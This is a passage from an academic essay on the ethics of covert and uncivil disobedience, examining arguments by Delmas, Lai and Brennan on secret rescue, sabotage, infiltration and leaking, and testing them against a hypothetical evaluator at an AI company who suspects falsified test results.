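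Delmas develops the point in her 2021 essay *Uncivil disobedience in an uncivil society*, arguing that it is a mistake to call uncivil acts failures for leaving the public unconvinced when persuasion was not their aim. People who attacked slave patrols wanted to defend the enslaved, and people who attack whaling ships want to save whales. By the same reasoning, persuading the public would not make up for failing to protect anyone.

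Greenawalt's point that surrendering after one rescue may prevent the next also applies to people who run illegal abortion services. In *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience* (2026), Delmas defends evasion where the goal depends on it and, like Scheuerman, where a person faces a very harsh penalty. She cites American animal-rights activists who went to prison for years, by her account solely for publicising and supporting other people's protests online. Her reasoning about penalties applies to public protest as well as to rescue, but it justifies only avoiding punishment, not disguising an act that the person could safely perform in the open.

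This answers the argument from communication, but not the argument that a person who secretly frustrates a democratic decision escapes accountability to the majority. People who secretly shelter migrants do escape it, but two features of their case weaken the objection. Migrants cannot vote in the country whose laws endanger them, so the majority is not deciding only its own affairs. The practice is also publicly known, even though each rescue is secret. Citizens know that some people shelter migrants and that some doctors provide illegal abortions, so they can debate whether this is right without knowing who does it, which they cannot do for a covert act that belongs to no publicly known practice.

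### The limits on uncivil acts

Delmas does not think that sincere conviction is enough. The Ku Klux Klan acted on principle, she observes in the NUPR interview, and its terror was abhorrent. The book sets out constraints that, as Greenwood-Reeves summarises them, apply to resisters generally:

- They should respect other people's interests, including life and physical integrity.
- They should respect pluralism and the equal standing of all citizens, whatever their race or faith.
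- They should respect the system of fundamental rights within the constitutional order.
- Their actions should be proportionate to the injustice, and should do the least harm that will achieve the result.

In the interview she adds that the cause must be worthwhile and the means reasonably related to it. She also distinguishes harm from disruption. Activists who stage an illegal performance to shock the public may aim for the greatest possible effect, provided they hurt nobody, but she holds violence to the stricter tests of necessity and proportionality that philosophers apply to war. She rejects punching Nazis, and the violence she defends in the book is mainly self-defence and the defence of others, such as by Black patrols that protected their neighbourhoods when Southern police would not.

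Her 2026 book explains the two tests. An act is necessary if no less harmful course would avert the threat, given each course's chance of success and possible effects on bystanders. It is proportionate if the harm is not too great for the threat it averts, and harm to people responsible for the wrong counts for less than harm to the innocent. Like some other writers, Delmas distinguishes property damage from violence, so she neither forbids nor excuses such damage automatically. She notes that Earth First!, the American environmental group whose members spiked trees in Oregon in 1983, gave notice and marked some of the trees to reduce the danger to loggers. She still calls the tactic potentially dangerous, since damage to equipment can injure the people who use it.

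She also denies that anyone has a general right to uncivil disobedience. The right to civil disobedience that Lefkowitz and Brownlee defend protects people even when their cause is mistaken, much as free speech protects foolish opinions. Delmas considers such a right essential where people disagree about justice, but she does not extend it to uncivil acts, which may burden others more heavily. A civil disobedient with a bad cause can therefore still say that she acted within her rights, whereas an uncivil disobedient, such as someone who acts in secret, has a defence only if her particular act was justified.

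The constraint on harm is difficult to apply when nobody can foresee the consequences. Greenwood-Reeves mentions leaks of confidential information, which may endanger people long after publication. He takes Delmas to be reminding readers that tolerating an unjust policy also has unpredictable consequences. That is true, but if a resister knows equally little about both dangers, her ignorance gives her no reason to choose the leak. She needs some evidence that leaving things alone is worse, and she should count a risk to other people's lives against leaking even if no one dies.

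### Judging injustice without deceiving oneself

A duty to resist is dangerous when people misjudge what is unjust, and Delmas accepts that they sometimes will. Injustice can happen in private, and ideology, which she understands as widely shared beliefs that disguise unjust relations, can make it look natural or deserved. Ideology can also distort the judgement of the person who wants to resist. An activist who murders an abortion provider, for example, may be entirely sure he is right.

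Part of Delmas's remedy is to develop two character traits, vigilance and open-mindedness. Vigilance is the capacity to detect propaganda and self-deception through critical reflection, and open-mindedness is a willingness to discuss moral questions with others and be changed by the discussion. Introspection is not enough to develop either, so people also need to mix with those whose lives differ from their own. Finlay describes this as a set of second-order duties to gather information, deliberate and judge well. They are second-order because people fulfil them to find out what else they ought to do.

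The rest of her remedy is to talk with other people, and in the NUPR interview she says that it is "really important that we talk to each other all the time". She sees resistance as a collective task and expects people to do it better in organised movements. Secrecy makes this advice harder to follow, though not impossible. The people who ran the Underground Railroad, the network that helped fugitive slaves escape, worked with others who could question a reckless plan. Someone who acts alone and tells nobody lacks that check, and a small group of people who already agree may be little better. Delmas's defence of covert action is therefore more convincing for a member of a network than for someone acting alone.

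According to Greenwood-Reeves, Delmas responds to the complaint that individuals make mistakes by arguing that informed and sincere inquiry is better than giving up moral inquiry and obeying arbitrarily. But people who doubt their own judgement can also resist openly, or in a way that others can reverse, so that someone may correct the mistake. The risk of error is therefore a better argument for choosing reversible acts than for passive obedience.

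In 2026 Delmas took up the hardest example for her view, the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many of the rioters believed that the election had been stolen and that they were defending the constitution. Delmas argues that they still could not claim a duty to resist, because there was demonstrably no evidence of widespread fraud and each of them had ready access to that information. She adds that nobody was threatening their basic interests and that they came for war and retribution. She concludes that no reasonable defence of uncivil disobedience could include what they did.

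Delmas's verdict is sound. She does not excuse the rioters for sincerely believing they were right, but only because they could easily have found out that they were wrong. Applied consistently, that standard requires all resisters to look for evidence against their own views before acting. It is less helpful when the decisive evidence is confidential or experts disagree about it.

### Whether "uncivil" is a useful category

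Scheuerman, who also wrote the essay *Why Not Uncivil Disobedience?*, objects to the concept itself. In passages that Delmas quotes, he calls it a "residual category". He says its defenders use it for everything that fails a narrow and controversial definition of civil disobedience, including offensive but nonviolent protest, sabotage, armed resistance, vigilantism and whistleblowing. He thinks using one label for all of these will lead people to neglect the different circumstances in which each might be acceptable.

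Delmas's own examples show what he means, because a principle that justified all of them would have to be extremely vague. *Uncivil Disobedience*, her chapter in a 2020 collection on protest, begins with seven cases, including the suffragettes who smashed shop windows in London, the Russian band Pussy Riot's protest song in a Moscow cathedral, activists who rescue animals from laboratories, Snowden's leak, and the 1992 Los Angeles riots.

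Delmas agrees that calling an act uncivil disobedience does not justify it, and she proposes dividing the category into types of act. A defender of an uncivil act must first define its type and work out when acts of that type are justified, then ask whether the act suited the particular injustice. A good argument for secret abortion services would tell us very little about whether property damage in a riot is justified. Delmas adds that broad definitions of civil disobedience, including Scheuerman's, also group very different acts together. His defenders can answer that the acts they include share a respect for law, whereas nothing comparable unites the acts in Delmas's category.

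Delmas keeps the general term "uncivil disobedience" for practical reasons, even though each type of act needs its own justification. Most people picture civil disobedience as open, peaceful and polite, and attempts to extend the term to Snowden seldom persuade them. She thinks it is more honest to concede that his act was uncivil and then ask whether it was right. Her approach also respects how some activists saw themselves, such as the suffragettes, who described themselves as soldiers in a civil war. The political theorist Erin Pineda, whose criticism Delmas also reports, worries that if theorists call every militant act uncivil, "civil" will refer only to a tame version of protest that misrepresents how disruptive the civil rights movement was.

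Scheuerman's practical warning, which Delmas has in effect accepted, matters more than the dispute about the word. The claim that uncivil disobedience is sometimes justified does not help someone choose between leaking a document and damaging a machine.

In *The Ethics of (Un)Civil Resistance*, a review essay on Delmas and Brennan, William Smith (2019) welcomes their case for going beyond civil disobedience but thinks the older tradition still matters. Delmas can agree with much of this, since she wants special protection for civil disobedience. She and Smith differ more about history; Smith notes that she thinks Rawls was wrong to count his own society as nearly just.

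### Whether incivility defeats its own purpose

Scheuerman also accuses defenders of uncivil disobedience of ignoring its "ambivalent, oftentimes unsettling historical record". The best-known evidence for this comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Delmas reports that they found nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 per cent of the time and violent ones about 35 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns attract more participants, and violence gives the security forces a reason to stay loyal to the government.

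Delmas has several replies. The data leave out nonviolent movements that governments crushed before anyone reported on them. Some campaigns the researchers counted as nonviolent, such as the struggle against apartheid, had violent elements. All the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence, so the results may not apply to reform movements. Chenoweth has also found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen sharply since 2006. None of this shows that violence works better. Delmas herself cites the philosopher Avia Pasternak, who holds that violent tactics may bring short-term gains, such as media attention, but that there is no evidence they make domestic movements more effective in the long run.

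Delmas's most relevant reply is that covert acts need not be violent. In the 2021 essay, she points to "Deep Throat", the anonymous source who helped the *Washington Post* investigate President Nixon's role in Watergate. His anonymity did not turn the public against the newspaper or win sympathy for Nixon. In her 2026 book, she adds the activists who broke into an FBI office, took more than a thousand classified documents and passed them anonymously to reporters. The resulting coverage helped to end an unconstitutional FBI programme. Both examples are selected successes, so they cannot show how often leaks succeed, but they do show that findings about violent uprisings are weak evidence against anonymous disclosure.

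A related objection is that incivility damages civic friendship, which Rawls called mutual trust: the respect and forbearance that allow people who disagree to live together. Delmas thinks that people may put civic friendship at risk when the state has publicly committed itself to everyone's equal status, some citizens do not have that status in practice, and the public does not recognise the denial as an injustice. In those conditions, she argues, civic friendship is already an illusion for the people left out, and uncivil protest reveals its absence.

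This argument persuasively defends angry protest by people whom society ignores. It gives less support to covert action, because a hidden act reveals nothing. It also gives little support to well-placed citizens, who are already treated as equals and have no exclusion of their own to expose.

### Acting on other people's behalf

Finlay asks who has the right to begin resisting. Because Delmas argues from duties of fairness and rescue, her theory often addresses people who benefit from an injustice or witness it. Revolutionary writers more often started from the victims' point of view. John Stuart Mill held that people can win real freedom only through their own efforts, and Marx and Engels also tried to see the struggle from the point of view of the oppressed. Finlay suspects that, from this point of view, resistance looks less like a duty than a right that victims may choose when to exercise.

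Finlay has two reasons for letting the oppressed choose. Only they can say with authority that they are ready for a struggle. And when resistance fails or provokes a crackdown, they usually suffer most, although they did nothing to cause the injustice. An outsider who starts a fight for them risks their safety. Finlay's example is the Provisional IRA, the armed group to which Bobby Sands belonged. It claimed to fight for the nationalist minority in Northern Ireland, yet throughout its campaign most nationalist voters supported a party that rejected violence.

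Delmas could reply that she urges people to listen to the victims of oppression, discusses solidarity at some length, and gives each person discretion over how to resist, so nobody has a duty to start an uprising that the victims do not want. Her central cases of rescue also avoid the problem almost entirely. When a fugitive knocked at a farmhouse door, the farmer was helping someone who had already decided to run.

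But this reply works only where there are identifiable victims who can ask for help or refuse it. When the danger threatens the general public, or people it has not yet harmed, nobody can consent on their behalf. A resister who takes a serious risk in such a case is deciding for them what risks they will bear. She has more reason to choose an act that informs them and lets them decide than one that settles the matter without their knowledge.

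### What her central cases have in common

Delmas's defence of covert action is most convincing when the victims are an oppressed group whom the law leaves unprotected, the injustice is plain, and lawful remedies have failed or never existed. All three were true when people hid fugitive slaves.

Slaves and undocumented migrants could not vote on the laws that endangered them, so the majority has a weaker complaint when a rescuer bypasses it. Members of the general public who face a hidden danger have political rights but lack information. The Samaritan duty may still apply to them, since it depends on danger, not oppression. But in Delmas's cases, the people in need are usually already in trouble, and the helper knows what would help.

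Following Amartya Sen, Delmas holds that people can recognise injustice more easily than they can define justice. She relies on wrongs that many would acknowledge, such as violations of fundamental rights, abusive treatment and unequal political representation. Sevel replies that this has little support as a general principle about moral knowledge, and that it lets her pass quick verdicts on complicated cases. His criticism does not apply to slavery, but it matters a good deal when a wrong depends on disputed facts or technical forecasts, because nobody can recognise such a wrong by moral insight alone.

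A person who can still turn to a working regulator, court or newspaper has less reason to act covertly, but a remedy that exists only on paper may not help. The Freedom Riders set out fifteen years after the US Supreme Court had ruled against segregation in interstate travel, and Southern authorities had ignored the ruling. Fugitive slaves could not turn to the law at all, since it required their return.

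Delmas does not discuss AI companies here, but the evaluator from the first section seems to match these cases poorly. The model might endanger the public at large, the evaluator's evidence of a wrong is test results that she may have misunderstood, and she has not yet tried the Attorney General. Among Delmas's examples, the evaluator has more in common with Snowden, whose leak also concerned a concealed wrong to the general population. But Delmas does not defend Snowden in the way she defends people who shelter migrants. She calls government whistleblowing "political vigilantism" and sets separate conditions for it, which depend on who has the authority to keep a secret.

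## Two further arguments for covert resistance: Lai and Brennan

Delmas bases her case for secret lawbreaking on a duty to resist injustice. Ten-Herng Lai and Jason Brennan defend such lawbreaking without relying on that duty. Lai argues that liberals who approve of civil disobedience accept premises that also justify some uncivil disobedience. Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, argues that the ordinary right to defend people against attack still applies when the attacker works for the state.

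### An inconsistency in the liberal view

Lai addresses philosophers who believe that people in a reasonably just society have a pro tanto duty to obey the law. He attributes to them an "Orthodox View" that combines two claims:

- **The Positive Thesis:** civil disobedience is justified in a reasonably just society when, and because, it is the right response to the considerations that normally support obeying the law.
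- **The Negative Thesis:** uncivil disobedience is never justified in such a society.

Lai thinks that anyone who accepts the Positive Thesis should give up the Negative Thesis. Suppose people should obey the law because obedience promotes justice. The Positive Thesis then permits an illegal sit-in when the sit-in would promote justice better than obedience would. This reasoning depends on what promotes justice, not on whether the act is civil. So if a secret leak would sometimes promote justice better than either obedience or a sit-in would, the same reasoning permits the leak. Liberals must therefore conclude either that civil disobedience is never justified in a reasonably just society or that uncivil disobedience sometimes is.

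Lai does not say whether people have a duty to obey the law, or whether justified disobedience is a duty or merely permissible. This makes his argument more modest than Delmas's and harder to reject.

Lai considers two ways liberals could answer his argument. First, they could define "civil" broadly enough to cover every justified act, as some critics of Rawls have begun to do. Lai replies that this is circular, since an act would count as justifiable because it is civil and as civil because it is justifiable. Second, they could say that uncivil disobedience is justified only in less just societies, drawing on the philosopher A. John Simmons, who argues that Rawls's theory applies only to nearly just ones. Lai replies that even a reasonably just society has flaws, such as concealed misconduct by officials, that uncivil acts may correct better than civil ones.

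### Justice, rescue and democracy

Philosophers disagree about why people should obey the law, so Lai makes his argument in two versions.

The substantive version is for people who value obedience for what it achieves. They may appeal to the natural duty of justice, the Samaritan duty or Raz's theory of authority. Keeping state secrets usually serves the aims behind all three. But when the secrets conceal serious wrongdoing, keeping them prevents anyone from correcting or punishing it, and Lai thinks a leak may then serve the same aims better. He says the same of sabotage against an industry that endangers people's health, provided the sabotage "will genuinely save people's lives". The argument depends largely on that condition, but it doesn't help a would-be saboteur find out whether the condition is met.

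Lai adds that militants can help moderates by making them look like better negotiating partners, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. In February 1965, Malcolm X visited Selma while Martin Luther King was in jail there. Coretta Scott King recalled him telling her that white people might listen to her husband more readily if they understood the alternative. The effect depends on people knowing that the militants exist, so damage that everyone takes for an accident cannot produce it.

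The procedural version is for people who think laws bind because citizens made them through a fair democratic process. On this view, civil disobedience is justified when it brings ignored people or arguments into public debate. Leaks are easy to justify this way, since voters need to know what their government is doing. Sabotage is harder to justify because it usually forces an outcome instead of offering a reason. Lai suggests that some laws against sabotage have little democratic authority, for example if companies got them passed while legislators never seriously considered protecting the environment. He concedes that breaking such a law would not improve democracy, but he argues that it would not conflict with democracy either.

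Sabotage might also enforce a democratic decision that officials ignore. Lai's example is Sea Shepherd, an organisation that confronts whaling ships because governments often fail to enforce the international rules on whaling. Lai also draws on John Locke and Philip Pettit to argue that powerful people will abandon democratic procedures whenever it suits them unless they expect to suffer for it.

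These arguments give little support to sabotage that nobody recognises as sabotage. An official cannot learn to fear resistance if he blames the damage on faulty equipment. A private enforcer must also be right about what the law requires, and if she works in secret, nobody can argue against her reading of it. The procedural version therefore supports anonymous leaks much more strongly than hidden sabotage. Lai expects his two versions to justify different acts but does not try to settle which.

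### Who bears the cost

A liberal could accept all of this and still object that uncivil acts do too much harm to be proportionate. Lai replies that some of them do less harm than civil ones. He thinks a leak of government secrets often causes nothing worse than embarrassment. Peaceful protesters who occupy an airport runway can do more harm than vandals who deface a public monument, because they can disrupt flights around the world.

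He also argues that whether a protest is proportionate depends partly on whom it harms. Philosophers of self-defence and war widely agree that a defender may impose more harm on someone who freely and knowingly does wrong than on an innocent person, and Lai applies this to protest. Sabotage that greatly harms a dangerous polluter may be proportionate even if a roadblock would do less total damage, because the roadblock harms drivers who have done nothing wrong. He suspects that an uncivil act aimed at the culpable may often be preferable to a civil act that burdens people indiscriminately.

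The philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes narrow proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable to it because of what they have done, from wide proportionality, which concerns harm to everyone else. Suppose that saboteurs damage a factory whose owner knowingly poisons a river, costing the owner a million pounds and fifty workers a month's wages each. The owner's loss counts for less under the narrow test, but the workers' lost wages count in full under the wide one and could make the sabotage disproportionate even if the owner deserves no sympathy.

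Lai's point about culpability is sound but hard to apply to large organisations. Damage to a company usually harms employees and customers as well as the managers who made the decision. And the full discount applies only to people who knew they were doing wrong. The evaluator in the first section cannot tell whether her company falsified her result or made an honest mistake, so she does not know how much weight to give its losses.

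His claim about leaks is hasty, because how much harm a leak does depends on what is in the documents. Some leaks only embarrass a government, but others can endanger people years later, as Greenwood-Reeves pointed out in his discussion of Delmas.

### Whether openness and punishment confer special standing

Liberals might answer that civil disobedience has special standing because those who practice it act openly and accept punishment. Lai agrees that accepting punishment is one way to show loyalty to a legal system, but denies that it is the only way. A whistleblower who ruins her career to expose official wrongdoing seems just as loyal. Someone who makes the state more just has also done more for it than most people who obey its laws.

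He then asks why respect for the law matters. He thinks the best explanation is that people respect one another by living under fair common rules and claiming no special privileges. But showing respect for rules that exploit people can mean showing disrespect for those people.

Lai has shown that a person can be loyal without going to jail. Rawls, however, wanted evidence of loyalty that strangers could check, and doing good for the state is poor evidence of a person's motives. Lai (2021) himself later gives punishment a larger role, treating civil disobedience as a costly signal, which people believe because the protester suffers for sending it. He argues that if a state stops punishing civil disobedients, civil disobedience loses some of its force, and uncivil disobedience may therefore become permissible.

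Lai distinguishes two kinds of openness, "identity publicity", where people know who acted, and "anonymous publicity", where they know what someone did but not who did it. He thinks openness matters because people should answer morally for their actions, and he argues that this only requires the public to know about the act. Citizens can praise or condemn an anonymous leak, and the leaker can hear what they say.

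Lai's distinction shows that people can act anonymously and still accept some moral accountability, though less than if they gave their names, since nobody can make an anonymous leaker answer questions. Sabotage that passes for a malfunction is not public even in this anonymous way. Lai does not draw this conclusion, but his account of why openness matters implies that such sabotage lacks something morally important.

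### "Sometimes" against "never"

The Negative Thesis is that uncivil disobedience is never justified, so a single justified case refutes it. Lai claims only that there is at least one. He requires disobedience, civil or not, to be necessary, proportionate and the best available response to the values behind the duty to obey. He does not estimate how often uncivil acts meet these conditions.

The liberals he has in mind also probably don't all believe the Negative Thesis. He lists Rawls as a supporter, but Rawls allowed that other forms of dissent could be justified in a democracy, and Greenawalt did not treat openness as an absolute rule.

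A liberal can therefore take a weaker position, that uncivil disobedience is rarely justified and that anyone considering it should presume it is wrong. She might add that people often overestimate the good their lawbreaking will do, so a public norm in favour of civility would serve justice better than letting each person calculate the benefits. Lai's argument does not refute this position, but it shows that the presumption needs support from facts about error and harm, because calling an act "uncivil" is not enough to justify presuming it wrong.

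### Brennan's moral parity thesis

In *When All Else Fails*, Brennan (2018) argues that people may resist unjust officials with what his publisher calls "uncivil disobedience", including sabotage, deception and the release of classified information. His central claim, the moral parity thesis, is that a person may use the same means to stop a government official as she may use to stop a private wrongdoer committing the same wrong. He contrasts it with the special immunity thesis, which holds that defensive action against officials, at least democratic ones, must meet much stricter conditions.

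Brennan supports parity with pairs of cases. One pair comes from *In Defense of Defensive Violence against Government Agents*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. In the first case, a terrorist is about to launch the American nuclear arsenal at Russia, and a civilian called Ann shoots him. In the second, Ann is a janitor in the White House Situation Room, and the person about to launch the missiles is the president. Most people approve of what Ann does in the first case, and Brennan asks what difference an election makes in the second.

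Brennan separates defensive action from civil disobedience in *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, an essay for the magazine *Reason*. A civil disobedient acts in public to change a law or the way officials enforce it. A defender acts to stop a particular injustice and may use deception or destruction. Someone who lies to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is not trying to reform the law on murder, and announcing the lie would defeat its purpose. Much of the liberal case for openness therefore does not apply to her.

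The same distinction limits the theory. In a 2019 interview for *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, a series on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Brennan says that his book offers no theory of social change. A person who fights back while a bully is pushing him is defending himself, but if he beats up the bully a year later, he is taking revenge. Brennan thinks violence and deceit are often useful for stopping an immediate injustice but less effective at producing lasting reform.

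Brennan assumes parity and then rejects each argument for special immunity. The most important argument is that governments have authority, meaning that their commands create a duty to obey. He doubts that any government has such authority. Even if governments have authority to set taxes or speed limits, he argues, a defender of immunity must show that they also have authority to commit severe injustices. Benefiting from public services may oblige someone to pay taxes in return, but it does not oblige her to let the police beat a prisoner.

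In *When All Else Fails*, a largely favourable review in The Philosophers' Magazine, a self-described anarchist suggests that this method may prove too little. When someone says that officials are immune because they have a certain feature, Brennan imagines a private person with the same feature. If that person would not be immune, the feature is irrelevant. If he would be, officials and private people are still on a par. The reviewer suspects that parity is close to a tautology, since it holds in either case.

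The reviewer still thinks the parity thesis is correct, but his point matters for anyone applying it. Officials may often have information, training or supervision that makes interfering with them wrong. The thesis allows for this if a private person with the same advantages would receive the same treatment, but it rules out immunity based on the office alone.

### The conditions for defending others

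Parity is conditional, so Brennan does not strictly need his own theory of when defence is permissible. In a draft paper posted on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *When May We Kill Government Agents?*, he sketches one from McMahan's work and the English common law. The draft concerns killing, but the book extends the approach to lying, theft, sabotage and the destruction of property. The main conditions are:

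- **Unjust harm.** The target must be committing or threatening a serious wrong, and the defender must not have started the conflict.
- **Imminence.** The danger must be close, though the defender need not wait until the last possible second.
- **Necessity.** No good alternative exists. Ann could try to reason with a man who is shooting at children, but this is so unlikely to work that she need not try it first.
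- **Proportionality.** The defence must suit the threat. Brennan says he may kill to prevent a rape but not to stop someone throwing mud at him.
- **Justified belief.** The defender must reasonably believe that the danger is real and that her action is necessary. She may be reasonable and still have doubts.

Necessity resembles Rawls's condition of last resort, but it depends on how much time is left to prevent the harm. Brennan accepts that peaceful methods come first when they work equally well, but he points out that a vote or a letter to a newspaper cannot save a man whom a police officer is choking. A wrong that will unfold over several months gives courts, journalists and regulators far more time to act, so necessity may rule out secret action in an office even though it permits immediate force in the street.

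Smith complains in *The Ethics of (Un)Civil Resistance* that Brennan never explains which unjust harms justify defensive action. Smith cannot tell, for example, whether Brennan regards compulsory taxation as a threat to property that people may resist illegally. Brennan makes the problem worse in his *Reason* essay. He says that parity permits businesses to evade "excessive taxes" and to lie about complying with unfair regulations, although the essay's principle of defence requires an imminent and severe injury. An excessive tax bill is much less severe than a beating, so either the standard of severity is much lower than his main examples suggest, or these permissions do not follow from the principle.

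### Sabotage from within

Brennan applies parity to people inside institutions as well as to bystanders. He thinks an official who promised to follow orders has no duty to carry out unjust ones. Brennan says that if he promised to obey a colleague in return for a salary, and the colleague told him to hack the neighbours' emails, the promise would not excuse him. He thinks police officers should refuse to enforce unjust laws, or "better yet" pretend to agree and then not enforce them. He praises Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who threatened to kill fellow soldiers to stop the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam.

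Brennan goes further and says that a person may take a job to resist from inside. A review of his book *When All Else Fails* in *Reason* quotes his claim that someone may enter the army or the civil service with the aim of sabotaging "some of its operations from within". The legal scholar Simone Sepe, who reviewed the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, reports that Brennan allows this only if the institution is corrupt. Sepe also says that Brennan devotes a chapter to people who seek power to use it defensively, such as politicians who lie to voters to prevent injustice.

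The claim about infiltration is much harder to defend than the claim about Thompson. Thompson saw soldiers killing civilians and had minutes to act. Someone who joins an agency to undermine it usually doesn't yet know which orders she will receive. She may have good evidence that the agency will commit further wrongs, but the danger is imminent only in a loose sense, and she has time to try other methods. If she works against the agency for years, she begins to look as if she is trying to change its policy, which Brennan says his theory does not cover.

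The word "some" in Brennan's claim therefore matters, because even a corrupt agency may do useful work, and the defensive conditions permit sabotage only of operations that are themselves seriously unjust. On this reading, a recruit may prepare to resist from inside, but she must justify each act of sabotage when the time comes, and her general opinion of the institution is not enough to do so.

Brennan's position on promises is persuasive where keeping the promise would mean taking part in a serious wrong. It is less persuasive for someone who never intended to keep the promise. She deceives all her colleagues from the first day, even those who have done nothing wrong, and that deception also needs a defensive justification.

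Brennan's view of the duty to resist is less demanding than Delmas's. According to Sepe, Brennan thinks that everyone should do something to reduce injustice but has wide discretion about how and when. Defence becomes obligatory for a person who is close to the wrong and can stop it without sacrificing much. Employees are often close to the wrong, but they can seldom resist without sacrificing much.

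### Coordination and trust

Sepe objects that Brennan dismisses political authority too quickly, mainly by attacking old versions of the social contract. He thinks Brennan neglects theories in which authority helps people coordinate when they disagree about justice. Citizens who cannot agree on what is just may still agree on which procedures deserve support. If everyone acted on a private view of justice, they would interfere with one another. Sepe imagines a civilian who attacks an officer because he thinks the officer is using force unjustly. A second civilian, thinking the first is the aggressor, attacks him.

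Brennan's demand to be shown a specific authority to commit severe injustice is a good answer to Sepe in extreme cases, and Sepe's argument assumes that institutions are not egregiously unjust. So they disagree mostly about wrongs that are serious but disputed. Sepe has the better case there, because common procedures are most useful when reasonable people see the same facts but judge them differently.

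Sepe also worries about trust. If the public knew that politicians may lie for a good cause, it would have less reason to believe anything they said. Opportunists could pretend to be acting for justice. An institution that expected some of its recruits to be saboteurs would presumably trust all its staff less, including those who raise concerns honestly. A widely accepted permission to act secretly might have all these effects, even though a single undiscovered act would not.

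### Mistakes and unclear cases

In *Is Belief In the Moral Parity Thesis Dangerous?*, Brennan addresses the danger of mistakes by arguing that a moral theory can be true even if most people would misapply it. The laws of physics explain where a baseball lands, but an outfielder who tried to solve the equations would never catch it. Likewise, Brennan's theory states which defensive acts are right, but people who try to apply it may misidentify them.

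This defends the truth of the theory but not its use as a guide. Someone deciding whether to sabotage something needs a method that works with the information she has, and Brennan offers only general advice to be "extra-cautious and self-skeptical". *Reason*'s review also quotes his view that the best response to many lesser injustices is to "suck it up and live with it".

Brennan adds that people are far more likely to obey when they should resist than to resist when they should obey. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Brennan reports that 65 per cent continued even after the other person had stopped responding. The result is good evidence that ordinary people defer too much, but weaker evidence about people already planning sabotage, who are likely to be among the least deferential.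 *When All Else Fails for Christmas*, an admiring Econlib piece on Brennan's book, concedes that people with radically different politics could use its arguments to justify horrible things.

Brennan agrees that context affects what a defender may reasonably believe. If Ann comes across what looks like a police officer about to execute someone, he says, she should presume that the officer has a good reason and hold back until she knows more. Sepe asks why the officer's better information does not then justify special immunity. Brennan answers that the same principle applies to everyone, but the evidence differs. For example, a police officer who hits someone with a baton is more likely to be acting justifiably than a stranger with a bat.

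Brennan is right about the principle, but Sepe's objection shows that officials can still have much of that immunity in practice. Where officials usually know more than the people watching them, a reasonable observer will seldom be entitled to interfere.

Statistics can also make interference too easy to justify. Brennan writes that about 90 per cent of drone strikes kill innocent people, and that a person might therefore feel free to shoot down any drone she sees. Her justification depends entirely on that figure. If it is wrong, or does not apply to the drone in front of her, she may destroy a drone that threatened nobody.

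Most of Brennan's persuasive examples avoid this difficulty because he stipulates the facts. Readers know that the president is about to launch the missiles and that Ann has no other way to stop him. The evaluator isn't certain what happened at her company, and she still has time to write to a regulator.

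## Anonymous whistleblowing and the public's authority over secrets

Someone who leaks a state secret overrules a democratic government's decision about what its citizens may know, whereas someone who hides a fugitive defies an unjust law to protect a particular person. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, therefore asks what is wrong with leaking before she asks when it can be right.

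Delmas defines government whistleblowing as acquiring classified information about the state without permission and disclosing it outside official channels, which makes it illegal by definition. The whistleblower may be a state employee or an outsider who steals the state's files. Delmas excludes disclosures about companies. She also excludes lawful reports, such as the one Sergeant Joseph Darby made to army investigators about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. She limits her argument to basically democratic states. She does not think the illegality of criticising the Soviet regime made it even presumptively wrong for Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn to tell the world about its labour camps.

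### Broken promises, disloyalty and harm

Officials with access to secrets usually promise to keep them, or at least accept confidentiality as part of the job. Delmas argues that the force of a promise depends partly on its content. A gangster who promises to keep quiet about his boss's murders has no duty to keep that promise. An official's promise normally has weight, but a duty to report serious abuse can outweigh it.

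A defender of secrecy might reply, following Raz, that the official's duty forbids her to weigh reasons at all. Delmas cites Brownlee against this view. Brownlee argues that the formal rules of an office are too general to fit every situation, so they will sometimes conflict with the moral responsibilities that give the office its point, and that the official should then normally follow the responsibilities. Delmas only summarises this argument, and claims only that a breach may sometimes be justified. Promises also cannot explain what is wrong with leaks by outsiders, who have promised nothing.

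Disloyalty is a weaker objection, because it concerns the leaker's motives. Two people might speak against the same war, one out of love for their country and the other out of contempt for it, and it would be strange to condemn only the second speech. Delmas thinks disloyalty matters when it leads someone to try to injure a legitimate state, but then the objection is really about harm.

Delmas considers how leaks can harm individuals, national security and public trust. Leaks can expose undercover agents, but a careful leaker can remove their names. Governments often exaggerate the danger to security. For example, officials said that the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave to the *New York Times*, would endanger troops. Delmas reports that no evidence confirmed this. She thinks public trust is worth having only when the government deserves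 it. But she admits that distrust can spread from a guilty agency to innocent ones, so leakers should consider that harm too.

The political scientist Rahul Sagar points out in *Creaky Leviathan* (2013) that governments usually have good reason to keep the damage from a leak secret, which makes the lack of evidence of harm less reassuring. Snowden's disclosures may have intimidated al-Qaeda, but they may also have helped China conceal its plans for the South China Sea, and outsiders cannot tell. In *Live and Let Leak* (2014), the journalist Jack Shafer says he thinks Sagar overestimates the damage and makes recommendations that are too restrictive. Delmas needs only the modest conclusion that the risk of harm does not justify condemning every leak, and Sagar's point does not refute it. But the government's past false alarms do little to show that any particular leak is safe.

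### Political vigilantism

Delmas finds a better explanation in vigilantism, in which people take back a power that citizens are supposed to leave to the state. The familiar vigilante takes over the work of the police. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee applies the idea to traitors and spies, who interfere with state control of force by undermining the institutions the state needs to protect itself.

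Leakers cross a similar boundary, but they do so to get the public to question how officials use those institutions, including how much officials conceal. Delmas calls this political vigilantism, which she defines as crossing the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how power is allocated or used. In a democracy, citizens have collectively decided who may keep secrets and who supervises those who do. They have a moral duty to respect that arrangement, and leakers breach that duty.

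This account explains why a leak needs a justification even if it hurts nobody and the leaker never swore an oath. It also says the leak is wrong because of the authority of a democratic state, which leaves open whether anything similar protects a company's secrets.

### Three conditions for a justified leak

The duty to respect the state's allocation of power is a pro tanto duty, and Delmas proposes three conditions under which breaching it may be justified:

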